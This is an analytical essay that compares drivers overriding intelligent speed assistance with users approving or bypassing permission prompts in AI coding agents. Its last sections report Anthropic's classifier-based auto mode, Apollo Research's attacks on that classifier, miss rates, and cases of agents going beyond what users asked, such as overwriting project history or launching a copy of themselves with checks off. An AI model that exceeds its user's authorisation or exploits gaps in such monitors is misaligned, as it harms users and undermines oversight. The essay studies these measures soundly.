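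Even if the correction is right and the average effect is near zero, some nudges could still work. Replication Index, a blog, calculates that true effects in the model used by Maier and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 0.3. With an average of 0.04, roughly a fifth of nudges would then have an effect above 0.3. The blog also reports that the positive effects in this model average 0.26, but this is weaker evidence for nudges than it seems, because the positive half of any bell curve has a positive average. The dispute continues. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) also adjusted for publication bias and reached a similar conclusion about attempts to change behaviour that affects the climate without paying people.

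### Defaults that people dislike

Nobody in this dispute estimated the effect of a default that most people dislike. Typical experiments concern organ donation, green electricity or vaccination, where many participants are willing or undecided. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspected that defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences and in groups whose members share a preference that differs from the default, but they had no data to test either idea.

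Other research supports this. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found that the advantage of a default was trivial or absent when people took longer to decide. A default may therefore have little effect on a driver who has heard the same warning every day for a month and has had plenty of time to decide.

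The 27-point average therefore probably overstates the effect of an unpopular limiter, and the real effect could be close to zero. Most of these experiments also record only one choice, whereas drivers with ISA must choose again every time they start the car. Trials in real cars are better evidence on both points.

### The UK speed assistance trials

Between 2004 and 2006, the University of Leeds and the engineering company MIRA lent 20 specially equipped Skoda Fabias to volunteers in and around Leeds and Leicestershire. Half of the volunteers were private motorists and half drove for work. Lai, Chorlton and Carsten analysed the driving of 79 people, who covered about 570,000 km, in *Overall Field Trial Results* (2007).

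Each volunteer kept a car for six months. ISA was off for the first 28 days, on for the next 112 and off again for the last 28. The researchers used the first period to measure how each person normally drove, and the last to test whether any change lasted without ISA. Switching ISA off again also helps to rule out other explanations. For example, if drivers had slowed down only because they were getting used to a borrowed car, they would have had no reason to speed up again at that point.

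The system was firmer than anything the EU now requires. As the car approached the limit, ISA restricted the accelerator signal, and it braked gently if the car went more than 2% over. If the driver pushed much harder, the pedal vibrated. Drivers could override ISA by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or flooring the pedal. The override ended as soon as the car dropped back below the limit. An emergency button disabled ISA for the rest of the journey, but the researchers told drivers to use it only if the system failed.

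The table gives results by road type. The 85th percentile speed is the speed that drivers stayed below for 85% of the distance, so it reflects the faster part of their driving.

| Speed limit | Distance driven over the limit: before, with ISA, after | 85th percentile speed in mph: before, with ISA, after | Distance with ISA overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43.2%, 42.4%, 46.8% | 25.1, 23.4, 25.2 | 13.3% |
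| 30 mph | 39.5%, 35.0%, 39.0% | 34.7, 32.2, 34.8 | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28.4%, 23.9%, 28.5% | 43.4, 41.4, 43.5 | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 27.8%, 24.1%, 28.7% | 52.8, 51.0, 53.0 | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 6.8%, 5.7%, 7.6% | 56.3, 55.7, 56.0 | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 31.3%, 24.5%, 33.0% | 78.0, 73.7, 76.9 | 16.3% |

ISA clearly reduced the distance driven over the limit on every type of road except those with limits of 20 and 60 mph. Only about half of the drivers used any 20 mph roads, and most of those who did used them only briefly. The 60 mph roads were mainly rural, and drivers rarely reached the limit there even without ISA.

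On 30 mph roads, drivers were over the limit for 35% of the distance with ISA in operation, although they had overridden it for only 8%. Much of the difference arose because the engineers had left some slack so that a car could reach the limit uphill, which let it go slightly over on flat ground. The system also needed time to slow the car after it entered a lower limit. Drivers were therefore only slightly over the limit for much of this distance. ISA mostly affected the highest speeds and had almost no effect on driving below the limit, so the distance driven over the limit understates its effect.

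Drivers overrode ISA most on 70 mph roads, which are mostly motorways, possibly because they thought speeding was more acceptable there than in towns. Lai and colleagues also found that drivers overrode it more often per 500 km as they gained experience, with no common point at which the increase levelled off. Over the same four months, drivers became more confident that they could disengage the system, which fits the idea that practice makes a limit easier to remove. Their satisfaction with ISA dipped in the first month but then recovered, even as they overrode it more.

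Before the trials, the volunteers answered a questionnaire about how strongly they intended to speed. Lai and colleagues divided them at the midpoint into 38 "intenders" and 41 "non-intenders". They describe a general tendency for "those who need it most to use it least". Overall, the intenders overrode ISA more and rated it as less useful. Men overrode it more than women, and younger drivers more than older ones.

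Intenders overrode ISA more than the other group on 70 mph roads, but the two groups behaved similarly on 30 mph roads. People who planned to speed therefore accepted the limit for most of their driving in towns, where they were most likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists. Professional drivers overrode ISA less than private motorists in towns but more on 70 mph roads.

ISA restrained drivers while it was on, but they went back to their old speeds after the researchers switched it off. Average speed, 85th percentile speed and distance over the limit did not differ significantly between the first and final months on any type of road, even though drivers' stated intention to speed was lowest at the very end of the trial. Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *Executive Summary of Project Results*, did see some signs that very high speeds stayed rarer on 70 mph roads.

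The sample probably makes drivers look more compliant than they are. The volunteers had agreed to let the researchers record their driving, and the researchers turned away anyone with a conviction for an offence such as drink-driving, or with more than two accidents in the previous three years. A limiter on every new car would also have to restrain drivers like those they turned away.

### Do the drivers who most need ISA use it?

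Samantha Jamson, who also worked on the UK project, examined this question in two smaller experiments, reported in *Would those who need ISA, use it?* (Jamson, 2006). She tested ten people in a driving simulator and eight others on a 70 km route of real roads. Each person first drove the route without ISA, then repeated it with the system available, three times in the simulator or twice on the road. ISA was on at the start of each repeat drive, and drivers could switch it on and off with buttons on the steering wheel. Jamson told them to use it as much or as little as they liked.

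In both experiments, average speeds stayed about the same, but drivers spent less time well above the limit on roads with lower speed limits. In the simulator, the share of time spent more than 10% over the limit on 30 mph roads fell from 41% to between 25% and 30%. On real urban roads with the same limit, it fell from 18% to 13%.

The evidence on who used the system is weaker. On the real roads, people who drove faster without ISA also left it on less, with a correlation of −0.43. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the fastest driver always used it least, and zero would mean no relationship.) Jamson reports the result as statistically significant, but a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance among eight people. In the simulator, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.05. Faster drivers liked ISA less in both experiments. The UK trials, with 79 drivers over months of normal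 use, are much better evidence that drivers who are keen to speed override ISA more, and they show that this was mainly true on fast roads.

The share of time that a limiter is off can exaggerate the protection lost. On real roads, Jamson's drivers had ISA off for about 40% of the time, while drivers in the UK trials overrode it for at most 16% of the distance on any type of road. One likely reason for the difference is that an override in the UK trials ended once the car slowed down, whereas in Jamson's study ISA could stay off after the driver switched it off. But for most of the time that ISA was off, Jamson's drivers were below the speed limit anyway. They were speeding with it off for only about 10% of their driving time, which is not far from the UK figures.

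The exception was a stretch of rural road where the limit dropped abruptly from 60 to 30 mph. ISA was on only about 30% of the time there, and drivers often switched it off to speed. Some said they felt pressure from the traffic behind. Use also fell by about ten percentage points between the two drives, which were roughly a week apart. This is consistent with the rise in overriding in the UK trials, although two drives are too few to establish a trend.

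### Predicting lives saved

With only 20 cars, the trial was far too small to measure lives saved, so Lai and colleagues counted cases of sudden hard braking, which can indicate a near miss. They recorded 22 cases in about 340,000 km with ISA and 21 in about 211,000 km without it. The rate was about a third lower with ISA, but with so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

Researchers therefore predict the benefit from changes in speed. One common rule of thumb, which goes back to the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, is that the number of fatal crashes changes with the fourth power of the average speed:

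fatal crashes with ISA / fatal crashes without ISA = (average speed with ISA / average speed without ISA)⁴

In the UK trials, the average speed on 30 mph roads fell by 2.7%, from 26.70 to 25.97 mph, which by the rule implies about 10% fewer fatal crashes. On 70 mph roads, the average fell from 67.12 to 64.05 mph, which implies about 17% fewer. The estimate for 60 mph roads is 3% fewer, but the change in speed there was too small to distinguish from chance. These rough estimates account for overriding, because the average speeds include driving with ISA overridden. They may understate the benefit, since ISA reduced the highest speeds more than the average.

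Predictions also depend on how firmly the system acts. A version that only sounds a warning is predicted to prevent about 5% of fatal crashes. The European Transport Safety Council cites a 20% cut in deaths for systems that reduce engine power, and Jamson cites theoretical estimates of about 30% of accidents prevented by a limiter that drivers cannot refuse. These figures count different things, so they aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that firmer systems have higher estimates, because a warning helps only if the driver responds to it, while a system that cuts power works unless the driver actively resists.

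How often drivers leave the system on can matter as much as how firmly it acts. Suppose a system that cuts power would prevent 20% of deaths if everyone left it on. If it were on during only a quarter of the drives that would otherwise end in a death, it would prevent 5%, no more than a warning that nobody switched off. The EU lets carmakers choose a version that only warns, so the 20% figure describes what a firmer rule might achieve and is not a forecast for the current one.

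### A test of permission prompts

Permission prompts also let people override a limit, but the user has to respond to every one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with the company's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic compared human approval with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

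Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they handled permission prompts. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had let through, so adding a human check to the classifier would have raised the total from 937 to 943 and still let 110 commands through.

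The testers also got worse as the sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Ayres predicted that repeated confirmations would produce this kind of habit. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts might keep users more alert, but the early results give little reason to expect users to catch most threats.

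The contrast with the UK drivers makes sense because ISA stays in control unless the driver overrides it, whereas a prompt stops the work until the user clicks to continue. Users who want to finish a task soon approve prompts routinely, so a prompt can be on by default in every session and still restrain almost nothing.

With more than a thousand testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The artificial setting is a bigger concern than chance. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. People might be more careful with their company's database, although Anthropic's finding that users approve 97% of prompts in normal use gives little reassurance. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been faster or less careful to begin with, which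 would explain part of the decline.

Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment cannot show whether people would become more careful after a mistake, or how they would cope if dangerous commands were more common. It measures only missed dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The comparison also needs a count of how often the testers and the classifier each stop safe commands. If, hypothetically, the classifier wrongly stopped one safe command in a hundred, about 40% of sessions with 50 safe commands would include at least one false alarm, which could greatly affect whether users keep it on.

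Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It could therefore choose which dangerous commands to plant and which tests to publicise. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that a moderate bias in the choice of commands probably wouldn't reverse it, but the exact figures deserve less trust. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier with commands designed to get past it. After Anthropic made improvements, the classifier missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic warns that this figure does not describe ordinary use, where attacks are rarer and less deliberate.

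### What experiments miss

None of these experiments followed people for long. The UK drivers had ISA for four months, and the rate at which they overrode it was still rising. Over the 15 years a car may stay on the road, drivers could get used to the system and stop overriding it, or they could start disabling it out of habit. Anthropic measured a decline over dozens of prompts, while a professional programmer may see thousands in a year.

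The participants also could not choose a rival product, as real customers can. The UK volunteers could not swap their borrowed Skoda for one without ISA and stay in the trial, and Anthropic's testers could not switch to an agent that asked fewer questions. An experiment can therefore show that people tolerate a limit in the product they were given, even if many of them would have bought a different one.

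A small trial may also exaggerate resistance to ISA. Only 20 cars had ISA in the UK trials, and they shared the road with thousands that did not. Some of Jamson's drivers complained that other motorists tried to intimidate them into going faster. If most cars kept to the limit, that pressure would weaken, and drivers might find it easier to leave ISA on.

Politics also played no part. The participants had volunteered and knew the arrangement would end. No law imposed the limit on them, and no newspaper or party was telling them that it threatened their freedom. Even when most people leave a limit switched on, governments and companies can remove it if enough voters or customers object to having it at all.

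## Counts of which safety systems drivers leave on

Counts of the settings in people's own cars avoid two problems with trials, in which volunteers know that researchers are recording them and hand the car back at the end. The best counts come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. It sent observers to dealers' service centres to check how customers had set up their cars.

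### The dealership inspections

The observers looked mainly at lane systems. Lane departure warning alerts a driver who drifts out of the lane without signalling, while lane departure prevention also gently steers or brakes the car back into the lane. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that lane systems were on in 51% of 983 vehicles from nine makers in 2016. Other crash avoidance systems were on in at least 90%.

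IIHS repeated the count between August and October 2023 at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports that lane systems were now on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles. Automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of the vehicles where the observers could check it. Of the vehicles with a speed warning, 70% had at least the visual warning on, but only 14% of those that also had an audible warning had it on.

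The rates varied widely by maker. The number of vehicles is in brackets.

| Maker | Main lane alert | Lane system on | Speed warning on | Audible speed warning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Vibration | 78% (325) | 30% (181) | Not offered |
| Honda | Vibration | 75% (374) | 78% (60) | Not offered |
| Hyundai | Sound | 63% (202) | 81% (64) | 82% (11) |
| Kia | Sound | 56% (41) | 76% (21) | 87% (8) |
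| Mazda | Driver's choice | 99% (718) | 22% (164) | 2% (164) |
| Volvo | Vibration | 93% (724) | 90% (724) | 15% (580) |

The rise from 51% to 87% overstates how much drivers' behavior changed, because the two samples contained different mixes of cars. Mazda and Volvo had the highest rates of lane system use and made up about 60% of the 2023 sample. The rate across the other four brands was 73%. But among vehicles with lane departure prevention, use rose in Fords, Hondas and Volvos, so the mix of brands doesn't explain the whole increase.

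The 93% for automatic braking comes from only 293 vehicles. Most makers in the study either no longer let drivers switch the system off or have it reset to on at each start, and the researchers left those vehicles out. Ford's F-150 pickup had the lowest rate, at 86%. Ford lets F-150 owners switch the system off because they may fit equipment such as a snow plough to the front bumper, so some of the 14% who had it off probably had a good reason.

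Drivers who switched off one system also tended to switch off others. Vehicles with the lane system on were nearly twice as likely to have the speed warning on, after adjustment for maker, vehicle age and other factors. Cox and colleagues did not measure how the drivers drove, so their counts can't show whether those who switched systems off were the ones who most needed them.

The sample may also overstate how much Americans like these systems. The drivers lived in and around a large city with above-average incomes and education, and they had taken their cars to a branded dealer.

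### Why drivers left lane systems on

Between the two studies, carmakers changed lane systems in ways that probably made drivers less inclined to switch them off, such as adding steering help. In 2016, vehicles with this feature, called lane departure prevention, were 35% more likely to have the system on than those that only gave a warning. By 2023, 99% of the sample had it.

The 2023 data suggest an even larger advantage for steering help, of 54%, but only 22 vehicles had a warning alone. The warning was on in all 12 Mazdas and one of the ten Hyundais, so this comparison may reflect the brands more than the technology. An earlier study that Cox and colleagues cite provides better evidence. It found that drivers most used the prevention systems that steered sooner and prevented more drifts.

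Drivers may therefore accept a firmer system if it works well, but this might not apply to speed. Steering help keeps drivers in a lane they usually meant to stay in, whereas a system that cuts engine power stops them from driving at a speed they chose.

Several makers also replaced beeps with vibrations in the seat or steering wheel. Lane alerts often go off when there is no danger, partly because many people change lanes without signalling, and beeps seem to irritate drivers more than vibrations do. In 2016, systems with vibrating alerts were on in 54% of the vehicles that had them, and systems with sound alerts were on in 46%. Cox and colleagues cite a field study in which drivers who could choose their alert preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. Hyundai and Kia still relied mainly on sound in 2023, and they had the lowest rates of use.

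Some makers moved the off switch from a button to a settings menu. In 2023, lane systems switched off through a menu were on in 93% of vehicles, compared with 81% for those switched off with a button. After adjustment for maker and other differences, a system with a menu was 15% more likely to be on. This is consistent with the 2016 inspections, in which the Volvo XC90's lane-keeping system, which took several menu steps to switch off, was on in 86% of cars. Among Mazdas, however, the type of switch made almost no difference, since nearly every driver left the system on with either design.

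In the switching model, a few extra steps should hardly matter if the car keeps the setting. Menus do seem to matter, which suggests that many drivers don't think years ahead. They may press a button in a moment of irritation and never turn the system back on, whereas the irritation may pass while they go through a menu.

There was no clear sign that drivers stop using lane systems over time. Systems were about 2% less likely to be on for each additional 10,000 miles on the odometer, but about 2% more likely for each additional year of vehicle age. The observers saw each vehicle only once, so they could not tell whether any driver's habits changed.

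### What the 14% for audible speed warnings means

Cox and colleagues don't know every maker's factory setting for the audible warning. If the warning was off by default, 14% of owners turned it on, and if it was on by default, 86% turned it off.

The researchers did find the default setting for one Mazda, the 2017 CX-5. Its manual shows that the car came with the speed limit display on and the warning off. If Mazda shipped its other models the same way, the 2% with the sound on are owners who turned it on themselves, and the figure doesn't measure how many would have turned it off if it had come on by default. Mazda owners aren't generally hostile to safety systems, since 99% had their lane system on. Honda shipped three of the five versions in the study with the visual warning on, and 78% of its cars had it on when the observers checked.

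Of the 763 vehicles with an audible warning, 580 were Volvos, and the study does not give Volvo's factory setting. The overall 14% therefore mostly reflects Volvos, and it could mean that drivers disliked the sound or that they never looked for it. Of the 19 Hyundais and Kias with an audible warning, 16 had it on. That is too few for a firm conclusion, but it is a reason not to assume that American drivers will always reject the sound.

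The more encouraging 70% for speed warnings in general also depends heavily on Volvo. Across the other five makers, the share was about 42%.

Many cars let the owner choose how far above the speed limit the warning starts. Among drivers with the sound on, 28% had set the warning to start at 10 mph or more over the limit, compared with about 7% of those with only the visual warning on. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) therefore suggests that carmakers ship cars with the sound on but set to start at 5 or 10 mph over the limit.

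Setting the warning threshold as a percentage over the limit might work better than using a fixed number, because 10 mph over is much more dangerous on a residential street than on a motorway. Cox and colleagues give the example of a warning at 11% over, or about 28 mph on a 25 mph street. The European Commission's rules for ISA are stricter, with a tolerance of up to 3% on the limit that triggers a warning, or 1.5 km/h on a 50 km/h road.

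### Why inspections can't measure a system that resets

All the systems in both studies kept their settings when the car was turned off, so observers could learn what the driver had chosen by checking the car once. This method would fail for ISA in Europe, because ISA turns back on every time the car starts. An observer who started a car in a service centre would find ISA on even if the owner switched it off every morning.

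Among the American cars, 254 of the Mazdas let drivers change the lane setting permanently in a menu or press a button that disabled the system until the next start. The observers recorded only the menu setting, which was on in almost every car. They could not tell how often drivers pressed the button.

It is hard to predict how the American rates would change if the systems reset. Use might rise, because a reset would turn a system back on for everyone who had switched it off once and forgotten about it. However, speed warnings were optional equipment in the United States, so some owners presumably chose them, while European buyers get ISA whether they want it or not.

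IIHS favours systems that return to their default settings when the car restarts. The first test in its draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol*, published in June 2026, is to switch the system off, restart the car and check that the system is on again. Testers also choose the highest speed tolerance available, restart the car and run the remaining tests with the tolerance then in effect. A maker therefore can't do well by shipping a strict default that drivers can permanently loosen. IIHS has not yet decided how to turn the results into ratings.

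### How often ISA gets the limit wrong

Drivers may also switch off a system because it makes mistakes. In June 2026, the British company Thatcham Research published tests of three cars, driven for more than 4,500 miles. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* explains that Thatcham measured both the share of the distance on which the car displayed the right limit, as the EU's approval test does, and the share of limit changes that the car got right.

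| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars met the EU's requirement to show the correct speed limit for 90% of the distance driven, but the MG was wrong at about one in four changes of limit. Both figures can be right because most mistakes are brief. Suppose a car meets 50 changes of limit in 100 km and shows the wrong limit for 500 metres after ten of them. It is wrong for only 5 km, so it scores 95% by distance but 80% by limit change.

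The second measure is probably closer to what drivers notice. If a trip to work includes ten changes of limit and mistakes occur at random, the MG would finish the trip without an error about 5% of the time and the BMW about 36% of the time. But a car is likely to misread the same signs repeatedly, so a commuter could meet the same mistake every day. If the mistake is a displayed limit that is too high, the car gives no false warning.

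The size of the mistake matters too. The Tesla's mistakes were usually 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but larger ones. Thatcham's testers also saw readings of limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5 mph and 100 mph. Salisbury (2026), in *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*, notes that such readings could make a car brake or accelerate unexpectedly if ISA is linked to its cruise control.

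Thatcham wants regulators to test accuracy at each limit change. European Commission rules already require a car to recognise a numerical sign within two seconds of passing it, but only if the sign is undamaged, correctly placed and of a standard design. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the pass mark should probably be 90% of limit changes. Of the three cars, only the BMW would have passed. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has started to check ISA's accuracy on public roads. These drives cover around 1,200 miles in at least three European countries, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

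Al-Ani also said that errors are "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off". However, Thatcham counted errors, not how often drivers switched ISA off. *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* (Doyle, 2026) reports the company's more cautious view that repeated errors could lead some drivers to switch it off. This is plausible, since Cox and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers found a lane warning more pleasant to use when it gave fewer false alarms. But in a survey by the British consumer organisation Which?, most drivers who had disabled speed assistance said they felt they didn't need it, so greater accuracy might not persuade them to turn it back on.

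### The missing European figures

There appears to be no public count of how often European drivers switch ISA off. Under its reporting rules, the European Commission should have received at least five sets of manufacturers' figures on this by July 2026. Its rules also called for an assessment of how the different forms of feedback perform by the end of 2025. As of early December 2026, neither the figures nor an assessment seems to have been published.

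Surveys are a poor substitute for counts. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% of more than 500 German lorry drivers said they switched off lane-keeping assistance. A driver could give that answer whether they do it on every trip or once a month on a narrow road.

The next opportunity is the Commission's evaluation of the EU's vehicle safety rules, promised for 2027. ETSC (2026) wants the rules revised soon afterwards, partly because it thinks some technical standards are too weak to deliver the promised benefits. Without usage figures, lawmakers would struggle to tell whether ISA needs firmer feedback, a less convenient off switch or better sign recognition.

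### What the 2027 evaluation should measure

The share of driving with ISA on could be a misleading measure of protection. If someone drives 1,000 km and switches ISA off for the 100 km in which they do all their speeding, ISA is on for 90% of the distance but prevents none of that speeding. The evaluation should combine this share with manufacturers' figures on overriding and show how much speeding happens with ISA on and off for each type of road.

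A count of ISA use should also record muted systems separately. The rules let manufacturers offer a setting that silences the sound but keeps the flashing light, and a button that stops a single warning. The rules don't specify whether a car with the sound muted counts as having ISA on. In the American inspections, visual warnings were on far more often than audible ones, so how muted systems are counted could change the result a great deal.

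An average also doesn't show how use varies across drivers. If ISA is on for 80% of driving, every driver might switch it off on one trip in five, or a fifth of drivers might never use it. The second pattern would be more worrying if those drivers were also the fastest. The Commission does not allow the data to identify individual cars or drivers, but manufacturers could report how many cars have ISA off on nearly every trip. They could also compare ISA use in a car's first months with use in its second and third years.

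The figures may not represent ordinary drivers, because manufacturers may collect them from test fleets or from customers who agree to share their data. Test drivers may have little reason to switch ISA off, and customers who agree to share their speed with a carmaker are probably not typical speeders. The evaluation should therefore publish the source and size of each sample.

The figures would be most useful alongside details of each car's design. Before the European Commission adopted the rules, it heard doubts about whether the warning sound was effective and concerns that it might annoy drivers. The breakdown by form of feedback should help to settle both questions. The evaluation should also record how many steps it takes to switch ISA off and the car's error rate at limit changes. If a software update moves the off switch from a menu to the steering wheel, comparing the same drivers'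 behaviour before and after would show the effect of convenience more clearly than comparing Mazda and Kia owners.

Crash records could provide another check. Cox and colleagues cite a study of data recorders from crashed Hondas. Just before the crash, twice as many of the cars had their front crash systems on as had their lane warnings on. If European recorders also stored whether intelligent speed assistance was on, investigators could find out how often it was off in the speeding crashes it is supposed to prevent.

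## Usage records from AI services: permission prompts, content filters and rate limits

AI providers can count how often customers approve a permission prompt, change a setting or reach a usage ceiling, because every request passes through their servers. The public lacks this kind of data for ISA. Providers publish only some of these counts, usually to support a product decision, and outsiders can't check them. But the counts describe people working on their own projects, who have more to lose from a bad command than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

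### How users got around Claude Code's prompts

At first, Claude Code asked for approval before every change to a file and every shell command (a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to wiping a disk). Anthropic called this default "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users who found it slow could tell the agent not to ask again about a type of command, or start it in a bypass mode that turned off all the prompts.

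Anthropic published usage figures three times in 2026: in February in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and in August, when it announced a new default.

| Published | What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | Sessions in which new users approved everything automatically | About 20% |
| February | The same, for users with around 750 sessions | Over 40% |
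| March | Prompts that users approved | 93% |
| August | Prompts that users approved | 97% |
| August | Users who had ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands | 62% |
| August | Interactive sessions that started with prompts off | 25% |
| August | Plans that users rejected when the agent proposed them | 39% |

Growing trust or carelessness may not explain all of the rise from 20% to over 40%. Anthropic pointed out that some users may have wanted an independent agent all along and set it up that way as they got to know it. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from casual users from the start. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent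 autonomy*, a set of notes on the study. Some had apparently stopped approving each step in advance and instead watched the work and stepped in when it went wrong.

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an option called Auto-review, in which a second AI agent examines requests that would otherwise go to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved about 99% of them. A reviewer that examines every request can therefore approve even more than Claude Code's users did. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence of inattention, because testers stopped only 13.6% of them. Users rejected 39% of plans, so they are capable of refusing. But rejecting a plan may only mean asking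 for changes, and a plan is a few paragraphs of plain language about work that hasn't started, whereas a shell command is often a line of dense code that interrupts a job half done.

The 62% includes anyone who ever clicked "don't ask again", perhaps only once and for a harmless command. The figure for sessions that started with prompts off is more informative, because the limit had no effect in those sessions.

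Standing rules could remove almost as much protection. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reported that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, but didn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. The two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent because a Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can.

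OpenAI saw the same thing among its own staff, who presumably understood the risks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file permanently allowed the agent to launch a second copy of itself with the copy's checks turned off.

The switching model predicts this, because "don't ask again" turns a resetting limit into a retained setting. Anthropic put the number of prompts at dozens or hundreds a day. If each takes five seconds to answer, a broad rule that takes a minute to write saves that much time after twelve prompts. Prompts also delay work by more than the time spent clicking, because an agent that reaches one while its user is away does nothing until the user returns.

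### How auto mode replaced the prompt

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for one type of business account, and users had to switch it on. Anthropic extended it to other plans over the next few months, and from 10 July anyone could use it. In July Anthropic also renamed the old setting, in which the agent asks before most actions, from "default" to "Manual". On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that day. Users who had chosen another setting might see a single message offering to switch them to auto mode.

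Auto mode remained opt-in for about six more weeks for large companies on the Enterprise plan, developers who pay by use, and customers who reach the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), from 28 September sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code started in auto mode on every plan and provider unless someone had configured otherwise. A company can still choose a different default for its staff or turn auto mode off.

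Anthropic later reversed part of this change. On 29 September it extended the new default to unattended sessions on the outside cloud services, in which a script starts the agent and nobody watches. On 16 October it moved those sessions back to manual mode, without giving a reason in the changelog. A prompt works differently in unattended sessions because nobody is present to click "approve" out of habit.

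Auto mode checks only some actions. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so those actions run unchecked. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo, also run unchecked. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons through the case and may clear it.

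The classifier receives the user's requests and the action the agent is about to take. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission.

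In March, Anthropic found that the quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff, and that adding the slower stage cut this to 0.4%. At that rate, about 18% of sessions with 50 ordinary actions would include at least one wrongful block, though usually the agent would only have to try again and the user would not be affected. At Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block of any kind.

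Adding the second stage reduced false alarms but caused the classifier to miss more dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to go beyond what its user wanted. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of them, while the two stages together missed 17%. Because the sample is so small, the true rate for the two stages could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

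For some users, auto mode is stricter than what they had before. It suspends the broadest standing rules, such as those that allow every Python command, because the riskiest actions would otherwise skip the classifier. It also blocks sending code or passwords to outside destinations. But users can leave auto mode with a keystroke, and their old rules then apply again. In the terms used for ISA, auto mode is an opt-out limit, and users who change their default keep the new setting. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a few prompts still appear in bypass mode, including the one for commands that would delete critical folders, though users can turn that one off too.

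### What the flagged sessions can show

Besides its experiment, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

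These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't publish how often it flagged each kind of session. If monitoring flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions (1% of 6.3%) and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions (3% of 2.4%), making auto mode slightly worse. Auto mode has the lower overall rate only if monitoring flags its sessions less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That may well be true, but Anthropic would need to release the missing rates to show it.

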